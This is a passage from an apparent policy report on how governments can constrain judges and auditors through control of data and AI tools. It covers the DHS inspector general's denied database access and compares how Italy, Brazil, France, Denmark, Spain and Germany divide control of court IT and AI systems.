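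The Court of Justice ruled on her situation on 6 March 2025, seven months before the change to Polish panels. It held that a decision to withdraw cases from a judge must follow objective and precise criteria and include reasons, so that nobody can use it as a disguised disciplinary penalty (Wahl, 2025, *ECJ*). Her case differs from *Rowicz* because she had not asked to lose her files. The Court had already ruled on reassignment in a Polish case in November 2024, which the Supreme Court of Ireland (2025) cites in an overview of EU law as authority for judicial review of how courts compose their panels.

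Requiring reasons for withdrawals and allowing review of them is the right remedy, and a court could easily go further. It could publish every exclusion and withdrawal alongside the draw results, with the date, the official responsible and the rule that allows it. A party could then see, for example, that three judges were excluded on the morning of the draw, and ask why. Each judge's withdrawal rate would also show whether one judge has unusually many cases taken away.

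Publication works less well against decisions that look like ordinary management. An official can send a case to another court, as one did in Hungary, or file it in a category that other judges handle. A court president can also change which judges belong to a division. After a president moved Żurek out of his division, even a fair draw there could not have picked him.

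## What happens when auditors and inspectors general depend on the agencies they check?

Poland's Supreme Audit Office learned how the software that assigns judges worked because the justice ministry had to disclose this. Auditors get most of their evidence the same way, because each agency holds the records of what it did. AI makes access to those records more useful, since a language model or a fraud detector can read more files in a day than an audit team reads in a year. But it cannot find a payment or an arrest in records it never received.

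American inspectors general often also depend on the agency for their equipment. The 1978 Act requires the agency head to provide them with offices, equipment and communications. At the time this meant desks and telephones, but today it can mean the department's network, cloud contract and list of approved AI tools. Some larger offices run their own systems. In the others, the department's administrators may be able to read the inspectors' files, and the department decides which AI tools the inspectors can use. Supreme audit institutions usually buy their own equipment, so their weak point is mainly the data.

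### Eight databases at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security runs border control, immigration enforcement, airport screening and the Secret Service. On 2 March 2026 its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work for several months. Peters (2026), a letter by the senior Democrat on one of those committees, includes the full text of Cuffari's letter and his list of 11 refusals. Two refusals concern secret intelligence programmes, and the other nine concern eight databases, one of which his office needed for two separate projects.

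| Database | What it holds | The inspector general's access |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database | Immigration arrests and detentions | The immigration enforcement agency (ICE) withdrew it in November 2025, after about ten years |
| Integrated Security Management System | Staff and contractors who may see classified information | The department withdrew standing access in September 2025 |
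| BorderStat | Border crossings and inspections | The border agency (CBP) refuses direct access |
| TECS | Border screening | CBP refuses access |
| Unified Immigration Portal | Arrests, detentions and releases | CBP supplies ready-made extracts only |
| Secure Flight | Checks on airline passengers | The airport security agency (TSA) supplied extracts but refuses direct access |
| Integrated Decision Support | Immigration enforcement data | ICE refuses access |
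| CI2MS | Counterintelligence cases | The department's intelligence office refuses access |

Cuffari's staff had used the first of these in individual audits, and had also analysed it to find where problems were likely and so decide what to audit next. An office that loses such a database is still legally free to choose its own audits, but it has less information for choosing them.

An extract, a copy of selected records that the agency prepares, can mislead an auditor even if every record in it is correct. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often border officers hold people for more than three days. The agency sends her records of 10,000 detentions, of which 200, or 2%, lasted longer than that. But the extract includes only people who have already been released. Another 400 people are still in custody, 300 of them for more than three days, so the true figure is 500 in 10,400, or 4.8%.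 Even the most capable AI model available would arrive at 2% from the extract. If the auditor could search the database herself, she would probably notice the 400 open cases quickly. Cuffari made this objection to the extracts from Secure Flight, which his staff could not validate.

His investigators wanted standing access for a different reason. While they had it, they could look up a department employee without telling anyone. If they have to ask each time, the request reveals whom they are investigating, possibly to that person's colleagues. An AI assistant on the department's network creates the same problem if the department can read its logs, because investigators will type their suspects' names into it.

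The most serious dispute was over the CI2MS database. In early 2025 another law enforcement agency asked Cuffari's office to join a criminal investigation with national security implications. The department offered access to the database on conditions that would have required the office to describe the investigation to people who might be connected to its subjects. In July the department promised to open the database if the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, agreed. The director's authorisation arrived in September, but the department's intelligence office still refused access.

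The same office also refused to give Cuffari the formal briefing he needed before he could see another agency's secret programme, although that agency had approved him. He wanted the information for a review of how the Secret Service had handled threats before the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Trump's own appointees had no obvious political reason to delay that review, so some of the refusals may have come from an intelligence office's ordinary reluctance to share.

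### The department's answer

Cuffari asked the secretary, Kristi Noem, for help in December 2025. By his account, the department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that his office would first have to justify its requests under a framework of "six distinct variables". Cuffari said Percival also accused the office of wanting constant access to every system and warned against "fishing expeditions". Noem told a House committee in March that Cuffari had not explained what he wanted. "He wants unfettered access to every single thing in the department," she said, according to the Associated Press' *Noem defends Homeland Security Department in post-shooting appearances before Congress* (2026).

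The department's concern is reasonable, because a permanent login to a counterintelligence database is a security risk whoever holds it, and most organisations would want to know why someone needs one. But Cuffari's staff already notify the department in writing of each audit's subject, scope and objective, and the law allows it to refuse access on only two grounds. Either a statute expressly limits the inspector general's access, or the secretary decides to refuse in order to protect national security or similarly sensitive interests. In the second case, the secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, which then go to the president and Congress. Cuffari had never received such a notice from any secretary, and Percival cited no limiting statute. By refusing informally, the department kept the records closed without explaining why to Congress.

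Cuffari's legal position is weaker when a department offers him extracts instead of direct access to its data. The Act gives him access to records and other materials but does not mention logging in to a database, so a department could argue that it only has to provide a copy of the relevant rows. His best answer is that auditing standards require auditors to assess whether computer data are reliable, which they can hardly do with data someone else has selected. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

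An inspector general can do little to make a federal agency hand over information. The Inspector General Act allows inspectors general to subpoena companies and individuals but tells them to use other means with federal agencies. They complain to the head of the agency and then to Congress. Noem asked for a list of all of Cuffari's pending work, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider whether to stop any of it. No secretary has ever used the power to stop an inspector general's work, according to Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office (2026). Duckworth, a Democrat, argued in a letter to Noem that the grounds for using it are so broad that a secretary could find a pretext to halt any investigation.

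A department can also restrict who sees a finding. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how the department classified an important result from covert tests of airport security so tightly that only 13 named people could see it, two of whom worked for the inspector general. TSA, the agency responsible for airport screening, could not see the report, and the recommendations stayed unresolved.

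### An older quarrel

Cuffari is an imperfect witness. In 2024 a panel made up mostly of other inspectors general substantiated allegations that he had abused his authority, chiefly over an outside investigation into former employees who had questioned his qualifications. It recommended action "up to and including removal". Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026) reports that President Joe Biden took no action, and that Trump, who had appointed Cuffari, spared him in the dismissals of January 2025. His office also had management problems. GAO, Congress's auditor, made 21 recommendations about it in 2021, and Cuffari reported in a later bulletin that GAO had closed six and considered seven partly implemented. GAO has since examined whether the office can provide timely oversight of the Coast Guard, another part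 of the department. Slow reports may therefore have causes unrelated to closed databases. But his list gives a request date for each refusal and a project number for most, which makes it easier to check than a general complaint.

The dispute also began before Noem. The same bulletin lists reports of delays and denials going back to autumn 2021, under Biden. Grassley and Loudermilk (2024), two Republican members of Congress, wrote to then-secretary Alejandro Mayorkas about obstruction of the inspector general. The Washington Times (2024) reports their claim that every half-yearly report from the office since September 2021 had documented such problems. The refusals appear to have become more frequent since. NOTUS found that the department delayed or denied more than 20 requests in six months of 2025, sometimes giving "management preference" as the reason.

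Governments of both parties have withheld records from the same inspector general, and members of the opposing party have complained each time. This suggests that the incentive to withhold records comes more from the arrangement than from one secretary's character. A department nearly always gains something by delaying a critical audit and usually loses little.

In March 2026 the consequences were unusually serious. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, called on Noem to resign and said he would obstruct Senate business until the department answered him. Trump dismissed her later that month, although the immediate causes were an outcry over violent immigration raids, in which officers killed two American citizens, and concern about her department's finances. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, has encouraged staff to cooperate with the inspector general, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's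 Humiliation Sealed in Sweeping Purge* (2026), which relies on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In Just Security's *How Secretary Mullin Can Reform DHS* (2026), two lawyers for whistleblowers put restoring the office's independence first on their list of reforms, but doubted that Mullin would fully complete any of them.

Cuffari's office has kept investigating the department. By April it was looking into contracts that Noem had handled (ABC News, *DHS inspector general probing contracts handled by ex-Secretary Kristi Noem*, 2026). In July it opened a review of whether the department had broken the law by forcing senior staff into new jobs (Federal News Network, *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem*, 2026). In September it found that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns. The department told Newhouse that it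 was "simply incorrect" to suggest the employees had gone unvetted for years (*Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, 2026).

There appears to be no public confirmation that the department has reopened any of the eight databases. Even if Mullin has done so, a later secretary could close them again as informally as before.

### Fewer reports since 2025

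Audits by cabinet departments' inspectors general fell by an average of 15% and investigative reports by 25%, but the changes varied widely between departments. These figures come from *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the nonpartisan non-profit Partnership for Public Service, which compares October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. Inspectors general at two departments issued more audits and those at eleven issued fewer, including a 66% drop at the Education Department. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

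| Inspector general's office | Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Investigative reports against the 2020 to 2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average of cabinet departments | −19% | −25% |

Pasternak counted a smaller loss of staff, about 12% across all inspector general offices by early 2026. His figure is for an earlier date and covers the whole workforce, so big offices such as the one at Health and Human Services affect it more. That office went from 1,544 people to 1,359, and Homeland Security's went from 795 to 700.

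Staffing looks like the main cause in the table, which is plausible. The law requires inspectors general to carry out some audits, and they can mostly choose which allegations to investigate, so a shrinking office will probably drop investigations first. But three offices are a small sample, and they changed in other ways too. In May 2025, Education's acting inspector general, René Rocque, complained to Congress of "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" over access to documents and staff. She lost the post less than two weeks later. The same office recently reported that the department would not give it an organisation chart. Nobody can say how much of the 66% comes from missing auditors and how much from missing documents or a change of leadership.

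The government shutdown of October and November 2025 is another explanation for the fall in audits. It lasted 43 of the 182 days in the half-year, or 24%, and the comparison years had no similar shutdown. An office that closed completely would have lost a larger percentage of its working time than the average percentage fall in audits. Few can have closed completely, since some had money left from earlier years and criminal investigators often keep working through shutdowns. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when discussing how late the half-yearly reports were, but the shutdown must also have reduced the number of audits.

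The baseline is also probably a little high, because Congress gave many inspectors general extra money starting in 2020 to check pandemic spending, and some decline was likely once it ran out.

However, an audit often takes a year or more, so many of those published in early 2026 had started before the staff left or the databases closed. The effects of the refusals at Homeland Security should appear in later counts, if they appear at all. An audit based on an extract that nobody could check still counts as one audit, so these totals are a poor measure of lost access.

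GAO has lost access too. One of its employees told NOTUS that GAO did not start a couple of projects in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere". Projects that never start do not appear in any list of delayed or incomplete reports. The employee also said staff were working out how to get information from former agency employees or through informal channels.

### The joint council's money

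The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency coordinates the American inspectors general and runs services they share, including the websites of 28 offices and Oversight.gov, a public site that collects their reports. In September 2025 the administration halted money that Congress had approved for the council. According to Pasternak, the council had to furlough 25 employees and stop work for a time. MeriTalk's *DoD, Labor IG Nominees Decline to Say They’d Hold Trump Accountable* reports that several inspectors general's websites went offline.

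Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair, had warned Congress that whistleblowers would not be able to file anonymous complaints online with those offices. After pressure from Congress and the public, the administration released some of the money. Senator Charles Grassley, one of the two Republicans who had complained about Mayorkas, wrote to the White House budget office on the council's behalf.

The 28 offices lost their websites because they shared a supplier whose money the executive could withhold, even though each office still had its own budget and legal powers. A bill in the House would go further by abolishing the council and moving some of its responsibilities to the budget office. If the shared services moved there too, the president's staff would run the sites where federal employees report misconduct.

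### Overseers that run their own analysis

Some oversight institutions have built analytical systems that the bodies they check do not run. The best American example is the analytics centre of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that Congress set up within the joint council in 2020. Congress gave the committee $40 million in 2021, which it used to build the centre, hire data scientists and offer their help to inspectors general's offices that had none.

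The centre can compare records that no single agency holds. In January 2023 the committee reported that applicants had used more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans. Staff started with loan applications at one agency and relied on the Social Security Administration to tell them whether the numbers matched real people. An inspector general with access to only one of the two agencies' records would have struggled to find the pattern.

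The committee's history shows how such a centre can disappear. The committee modelled its centre on an earlier one that inspectors general used to track the 2009 stimulus spending. Congress allowed the Treasury to take over that earlier centre, but the Treasury declined, and it closed in 2015. The pandemic committee was itself due to close in 2025, until Congress extended it to 2034 and gave it more money.

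GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress. It runs its own systems, employs its own data scientists and gets its money from the legislative branch's budget. In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, asked to assign a team to GAO, as it had done at many agencies. GAO refused, saying that legislative agencies are not subject to executive orders. An inspector general whose files sit on a department's network would have found it harder to keep such a team out, because the department could have given the team access. But GAO depends on Congress for its budget, which a House committee proposed in 2025 to cut by about half. Congress did not adopt the cut.

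Staff at Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, built ChatTCU, an assistant that has answered auditors' questions since 2023 and can draw on the court's rulings and case files. The constitution gives the court its own staff, and the court keeps copies of many government databases, so its auditors can search them without asking a ministry each time. Brazil's government therefore has no role in the assistant's standing instructions or document store. But the model comes from OpenAI through Microsoft's cloud, so the court depends on two American companies that an American government might be able to pressure.

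India's Comptroller and Auditor General announced in 2025 that the office would develop its own language model, drawing on its large archive of audit reports. The office has had a data analysis centre since 2016. The constitution charges its administrative expenses directly to the national treasury, so parliament does not vote on them each year, although the finance ministry still helps prepare the figures. The archive is a comparatively safe source because the auditors wrote the reports and nobody can take them away. A model built on it will help auditors draft and search, but the archive doesn't contain current data on ministries' spending.

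In both countries the auditors own the tool but still need the government's data, which are harder to replace. An office that loses a language model can buy another within weeks, but Cuffari cannot get the border agency's records from anyone else.

### Auditing an agency's own AI

Agencies now use AI in decisions that auditors have to examine, so auditors need some kinds of evidence that paper files never contained. Suppose a benefits agency's software scores claims for fraud, and staff stop payment on any claim above a threshold. In November the threshold is 70, and the agency stops a woman's payments because her claim scores 74. In March the agency raises the threshold to 85, and in June an inspector general investigates her complaint. If the investigator tests the current system, it will pass the claim, and the obvious conclusion will be that an official overrode the software, when the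 official actually followed it.

To avoid this mistake, the investigator needs three records: the configuration on the day of the decision, including the exact model version; the history of changes, which would show the new threshold and who approved it; and a log of the system's inputs and outputs and what staff did next. With all three she can also ask, more usefully, how many other people lost payments on scores between 70 and 85, and whether the agency revisited their cases after it raised the threshold.

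Some of this evidence may no longer exist. Vendors withdraw old models, sometimes within a year or two, so nobody can rerun the claim on the November version unless the contract required the vendor to keep it. The agency may also have lawfully deleted the log if it did not count as a federal record. An inspector general who expects to audit such a system should ask for its logs to be kept before anyone complains.

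Log extracts are as risky as extracts of border records. If the agency selects which entries to hand over, it can leave out awkward ones, either deliberately or through a careless query. The auditor should take the whole log or draw her own sample from it. Unlike Cuffari, she can often get the log from another source, because the vendor often holds a copy and the subpoena power covers private suppliers but not federal agencies.

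### The cost of separate tools

The usual argument for letting auditors share an agency's systems is that separate ones waste money and put small offices at a disadvantage. Hull made a version of this argument when the joint council lost its funds, writing that it would be "incredibly inefficient and costly" for each office to relaunch its own website.

The argument about cost is sound, because a fixed cost is harder for a small office to justify. Suppose a secure system for running AI models costs $3 million a year however many people use it. For the inspector general at Health and Human Services, with 1,359 staff, that is about $2,200 per employee. For the Treasury's inspector general, with 156, it is about $19,200, and the office would sensibly go without the system. Some inspectors general have only a handful of employees, so their cost per employee would be higher still.

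But the saving comes from sharing a system, and an office can share one with other watchdogs instead of the agency it audits. If 28 offices split the $3 million equally, each would pay about $107,000 a year, or less than $700 per person at the Treasury's office. Using the department's system might cost almost nothing extra, so an office might pay roughly the whole $107,000 to keep its investigators' searches away from the department. That seems cheap for an office investigating a department's leaders, though a very small one would still need a lower share. The pandemic committee's work also supports pooling, since it found the 69,000 Social Security numbers by combining data from several agencies.

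When offices share a service, one withheld payment can affect all of them, as happened with the council's websites. But a shared service also has more supporters. When the council ran out of money, pressure from members of Congress recovered some of it, while a ten-person office that lost its only analyst might have attracted no attention. The risk is smaller if Congress gives the shared system its own funding for several years, as it did for the pandemic committee, and if each office keeps a copy of its own files.

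The saving also depends on who has the data. The Homeland Security inspector general has 700 staff, more than enough to justify its own system, but a better system would not have given the office access to any of the eight databases.

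## Who should buy and run the AI that courts and auditors use?

Supplying an AI system to a court or audit office involves paying for it, choosing the product, configuring it, administering it (running the servers and holding the passwords), and auditing it. Brazil's federal audit court does most of this for its own assistant, while an American inspector general on a department's network may do none of it. Paying gives a government leverage, but whoever configures the system and can read its logs has more direct influence over the work.

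Countries divide these jobs for their courts in four main ways. The justice ministry, the judiciary or a separate body can run the system for the courts, or the ministry can supply it while the judiciary audits it.

### Ministries in charge in Italy and Portugal

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 reserves for judges all decisions on how to interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and resolve a case. The same article puts the justice ministry in charge of regulating AI that organises court services or simplifies judges' work. Until the European Union's AI Act is fully in effect, the ministry also authorises every test or use of AI in the ordinary courts. It must first consult the national agencies for digital policy and cybersecurity, which both answer to the government. The article gives no role to the judicial council, which adopted its own recommendations for judges two weeks after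 the law was passed.

The arrangement fits the Italian constitution, which makes the minister responsible for organising court services. It is also practical, since the ministry can negotiate one contract and apply the same security rules everywhere. But while the law protects the judge's decision, it leaves the ministry in control of much of the material that reaches her.

In Portugal an institute supervised by the justice ministry runs the courts' computer system, which is why the vice-president of the judicial council called the government's dominance illegitimate. The council also has a practical grievance, because it is legally responsible for data in a system it does not control. According to CSM's *Proposta de deliberação* (2026), a proposal by the council's working group on AI, a 2009 law makes the council and the judge in each case responsible for processing the data in court files.

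Nobody supervises that data either. EU rules bar the ordinary data protection authority from supervising courts' judicial work and suggest a special body within the judicial system instead, but Portugal has never created one. The two judicial councils and the prosecutor general asked for such a body in 2018. In 2023 they drafted a law with the Court of Auditors, the country's supreme audit institution, but parliament has not enacted it. The working group now suggests creating the body directly under the EU regulation, without waiting for a Portuguese law, or starting with a smaller one for the ordinary courts alone.

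The Portuguese complaint is common. In June 2025 the ENCJ's general assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that lists digitalisation without enough judicial involvement among the common threats to the rule of law.

### The American law of 1939

In August 1939, Congress passed the Administrative Office Act, which took administration of the federal courts away from the Justice Department and gave it to the courts themselves. The department had managed the courts' money and supplies since 1870, although it was also the most frequent party before them. Homer Cummings, President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, supported the change after Roosevelt failed in 1937 to persuade Congress to enlarge the Supreme Court.

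The act created the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. The Supreme Court appointed its director, and a conference of senior judges supervised the work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes did not want to concentrate power at the top of the judiciary, so the act also set up a council of judges in each judicial circuit to oversee its courts. Federal law now requires the president to include the courts' budget request in the national budget without changing it, although Congress can still cut the request.

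The transfer has lasted, and the Administrative Office still handles budgets and pay and runs the electronic system lawyers use to file cases. The judges who supervise the office do not write the software, and they would not need to build an AI model either. But the separation was never complete. The General Services Administration provides most courthouses, and the marshals who protect judges belong to the Justice Department.

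### Judges in charge in Brazil and France

Brazil's constitution gives courts control of their own administration and budgets. The National Council of Justice, nine of whose 15 members are judges, supervises all of them except the Supreme Federal Court. In March 2025 the council adopted Resolution 615, which lets courts build or buy AI systems but requires them to classify each one by risk and register it on a national platform, where other courts can reuse it. A system that assesses evidence or applies the law to the facts is high-risk and needs an impact assessment and regular audits.

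Software that drafts text for a judge counts as low-risk if she supervises it and settles the final version. This is generous, since omissions in a draft are hard to notice. The council also set up a national committee on AI in the judiciary. Its members include judges, lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders, so people who lose cases because of a faulty tool have some representation.

The Brazilian executive has almost no part in this. The remaining risk comes from inside the judiciary. The resolution gives preference to tools that the courts provide and monitor, and a court president could use that monitoring to watch judges. A judge whose court offers no suitable tool may, under certain conditions, subscribe to a commercial one, which gives her some means of comparison.

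Brazil accepts these risks partly because its courts are overwhelmed. Satterthwaite cites more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment. She also describes VICTOR, a system at the Supreme Federal Court that helps check whether appeals are admissible. The system takes a few seconds to do a task that took a person 44 minutes on average.

France's Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, has gone further in building its own tools. Its data scientists, who work alongside judges and clerks, wrote the software that removes names from rulings before publication and released the code. They also built a program that suggests which of the court's chambers should receive an appeal. In April 2025 the court published a report that assessed possible uses of AI on ethical, legal, technical and economic grounds and favoured in-house development.

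The court chooses, configures and administers these tools, but its money comes through the justice ministry's budget. A ministry that disliked the team running them could decline to replace people who left. It could not easily change what the software does, and the loss of staff would be visible. The French arrangement also depends on a court with unusual prestige and a large archive of rulings. A small district court could hardly copy it, though it could use what the higher court has built.

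### A separate body in Denmark

There appears to be no well-documented case of a separate body running a language model for judges. The nearest precedents are the agencies that run courts in several northern European countries. Denmark's Court Administration, founded in 1999, formally belongs to the justice ministry, but the minister cannot give it instructions or change its decisions. Most of its board members come from the courts, and the others include a lawyer and people with management experience. If the board thinks the government's budget proposal is too low, it can appeal directly to parliament.

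An agency of this kind can hire engineers and sign contracts without asking judges to become managers, but it can still handle technology badly. In September 2009 the Danish agency launched a digital land register, and backlogs delayed registrations for weeks. The national audit office criticised the agency's handling of the project. The agency's independence from the minister did not prevent these problems, though ministries have failed at similar projects too.

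Who sits on the board matters more than the agency's legal form. Hungary's National Office for the Judiciary was also separate from the ministry, but its president still moved corruption cases out of the capital.

### Supply with an audit in Spain

Spain divides the work between the government and the judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial. The council's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which took effect on 30 January 2026, limits all judges to AI systems supplied by the council or the justice administrations when they do judicial work. The justice administrations are the ministry and the regions that run their own court services. The council audits the systems they supply and checks their quality.

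The instruction also allows a system to generate a draft ruling only when the judge wants one, and she must be able to change all of it. Limiting drafts to those a judge requests is useful because a draft that appears automatically gives every judge the same starting point, including those who never asked for help. The judge must review the whole draft personally and remains solely responsible for the ruling. Systems must also log their operations and prevent anyone from reusing the data for another purpose.

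The council had already secured the auditing role in a June 2024 policy agreed with the ministry, the regions and the prosecution service. The same partners keep a register of AI projects in the courts. Several administrations are working on software that drafts judgments, and the council has set data protection and AI requirements for one such project in the commercial courts.

The instruction is weakest on what happens after an audit. It makes the supplied systems subject to audit but does not expressly make passing one a condition of use. It also does not settle how often the council must audit, whether the council publishes the results, or who has to approve a change to a system the council has already checked. If the ministry edited an assistant's standing instructions the week after an audit, judges could apparently keep using the assistant until the next audit.

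The ban on putting court data into outside AI tools protects confidential files, but it also makes a good audit more important, because a judge who suspects that her assistant is omitting rulings has few ways to test it. She may use other AI tools for study and preparation if the information comes entirely from open sources. She could therefore ask a second tool a general legal question, without giving details of her case, and compare the rulings each one finds.

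The Portuguese working group copied much of the Spanish text in February 2026, but as recommendations, and with two improvements. Judges would put personal data only into systems that the council had supplied or validated beforehand. They would also state in a ruling that they had used AI, so a losing party would know to ask about it.

### What German courts required in Hesse

German judges went to court over who should run the technology they use, in a dispute about an ordinary computer network. The constitution protects each judge's independence, but Kannenberg, a former administrative judge in Hesse, points out that the courts are organised as authorities within the executive. In Hesse, a state computing centre under the finance administration ran the network that judges used. Sanders describes the case in *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten Los 1 für die Regierungskommission „Mehr Sicherheit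 für Nordrhein-Westfalen“*, an opinion on judicial independence and court software.

The courts kept their documents on local servers, on a network separate from the rest of the state administration. But the centre's administrators could open any document on it, including draft judgments, although they had no legal right to. Several presiding judges sued, arguing that the mere possibility of unnoticed inspection was unlawful.

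In April 2010 Hesse's higher service court, which hears disputes about judges' employment, allowed the arrangement on two conditions. The state had to adopt written rules that barred unauthorised reading of documents from the judges' decision-making. The justice minister and elected representatives of the judges, acting as equals, also had to be able to check that the administrators obeyed those rules. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2011. It found no evidence that anyone had used the network to inspect the content of judges' work, and left open whether the conditions were strictly necessary.

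In January 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the last judge's complaint. It accepted that a network could violate judicial independence if a prudent judge stopped using it because they felt watched without any control. It saw no reason for judges in Hesse to feel this way, because the executive had no right of access and the administrators were forbidden to pass documents on.

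Sanders also reports three objections from a critic named Held. First, a judge would notice an official walking into her office, but not remote access. Second, somebody in Hesse had passed on the master password without authority. Third, once courts keep their files electronically, a prudent judge who feels watched can no longer go back to paper. The third objection seems the strongest, because the Constitutional Court's test assumes that a judge has a choice.

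Berlit (2012), in *Richterliche Unabhängigkeit und elektronische Akte*, defends the 2011 ruling with an argument that matters for all four arrangements: moving the servers from the finance administration to a unit of the judiciary would not by itself protect judges, because court administrators are also outside the sphere of the individual judge's independence. Their protection depends on who may open which data, for what purpose, and who checks. Berlit would still not simply merge court data into the general government network, because he wants courts that hear cases against the state to avoid even the appearance of improper access.

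The Hesse rulings concerned administrators reading judges' documents, but an administrator of an AI system can also change what judges read. Berlit discusses a simple example of this problem. Family courts calculate maintenance payments with programs whose formulas the judge does not see, and some of those formulas may rest on a disputed interpretation of the law. He argues that such a program must either offer the alternatives or warn the judge that it has adopted one interpretation, so that she can do the calculation by hand. The same rule would suit an AI assistant. If its standing instructions favour official guidance where the case law is unsettled, the judge should see that instruction on her screen.

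Bavarian law provides for joint checking of the courts' data processing, which the justice ministry hands to a computing centre of the state tax office and to private companies. According to an agreement published by the Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz, the law created an IT council to safeguard judicial independence and monitor the agreed protections. The ministry made the agreement with the judges' representatives for the ordinary courts, which handle civil and criminal cases.

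### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who configures and administers | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry runs it (Italy) | Ministry | Ministry, after consulting two agencies | Ministry and its contractors | No judicial body named in the 2025 law |
| Judiciary runs it (Brazil) | Courts, from their own budgets | Each court, under the council's rules | Each court | The courts and the national council |
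| Judiciary runs it (France, Court of Cassation) | Ministry's budget | The court | The court's own team | Mostly the court itself |
| Separate body runs it (Denmark, for court IT generally) | State budget | The agency, under its board | The agency and its contractors | National audit office, for spending |
| Ministry supplies, judiciary audits (Spain) | Ministry and regions | Ministry and regions, with some council projects | Mostly ministry and regions | Judicial council |

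The Hesse conditions could improve any of these arrangements. Written access rules and a joint check require no new agency or budget, and the hosting can stay where it is. But they are a minimum, because they do not give judges a say in which model they use.

On this evidence, the best arrangement for courts would be for the judiciary to choose the product and control its settings and logs, with hosting left to whoever does it most securely. A body that does not run the system should audit it. The next best option is government supply with an audit, provided that the judiciary must approve changes before they take effect. Audit offices should keep buying their own equipment, and inspectors general could share a platform with other watchdogs.

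### What current norms ask

International norms support this approach but leave a large gap. The clearest source, Satterthwaite's 2025 report to the United Nations, recommends that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to use. It also recommends that courts publish key information about their systems so that people can challenge them, and that states pay for the judiciary's work on guidelines. These recommendations do not bind any government.

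CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) recommend publicly controlled tools suited to judicial work, with data and infrastructure controlled exclusively by the public authority that supplies the judiciary's information technology. In Brazil that authority is a court, but in Italy it is the justice ministry. The rule therefore protects courts well against a software company that wants to train its models on court files, but hardly at all against the executive.

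Article 5 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that 16 countries had signed by July 2025, goes further in principle. It requires parties to adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence. But "seek to ensure" is a modest obligation, and a government could point to the written guarantees in its constitution while leaving its ministry in charge of the software.

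The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. These systems are legal but need risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The Act puts most of the duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that offers judges its own AI assistant would normally be the provider, and the court that uses it would be the "deployer".

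A deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only if it controls them. A court whose ministry holds the logs therefore has no duty to keep them. Six months is also short, since many appeals last longer.

EU lawmakers postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Because of the delay, the Italian ministry's temporary power to authorise court AI presumably also lasts until at least December 2027.

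The Act also requires each member state to name an authority to supervise high-risk systems, and that supervision may not interfere with judges' judicial work. Spain's judicial council asked for the role in October 2024. A draft law that the government approved in March 2025 would give the role to the council's data protection directorate, but it had not become law by January 2026. If it passes, the council will have statutory powers to back its audits, which the 2026 instruction alone cannot provide.

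None of these rules forbids a ministry from running court software. In *Rowicz*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a lottery run by Poland's justice ministry, as long as its rules were transparent. The rules also don't protect auditors much. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for auditing public accounts, so a finance ministry could supply a national audit office with a scoring tool without meeting the standards that apply to a judge's AI research assistant.

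### Money and engineers

The most practical objection to independent systems is that courts can't afford them. Judges rarely know how to run a technology project, and engineers can earn more elsewhere. Court-run systems also attract attackers, and a court gains little by keeping its files from the justice ministry if a foreign intelligence service steals them. In August 2025 the American judiciary said it was strengthening protection for sensitive case documents after sophisticated cyberattacks on its case management system.

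Building good legal tools is also slow. Satterthwaite mentions an assistant that covers only the law on housing repairs in New York City. Gathering and digitising the material took five people 13 months. A national court system needs far more material, and someone has to keep it current.

Controlling a system costs much less than building one. Courts do not have to train their own models, and few do. In a CEPEJ survey of October 2025, 46% of the 33 countries that replied were using generative AI in their courts, and 74% of those relied at least partly on standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT. In many countries, the courts or judicial councils already hold the rulings that would go into a document store. Spain's council, for example, has its own documentation centre, which has supported some drafting projects.

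Suppose a ministry pays €10 million a year for an AI platform that serves 5,000 judges. Most of the money goes on licences, hosting and user support, which cost about the same whoever controls the settings. The courts could take over the document store, the standing instructions, the permissions and the logs with a team of ten people. At €100,000 each, the team would cost €1 million a year, or €200 per judge, and the ministry would save part of that by no longer doing this work.

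The same team would cost more per judge in a small country, about €3,300 each in one with 300 judges. Such a country could use a smaller team, share one between its branches of courts, or follow Hesse and let a state centre run the machines under joint supervision. Insisting on a fully separate system that nobody could maintain would be a mistake, because judges would then turn to unapproved commercial tools.

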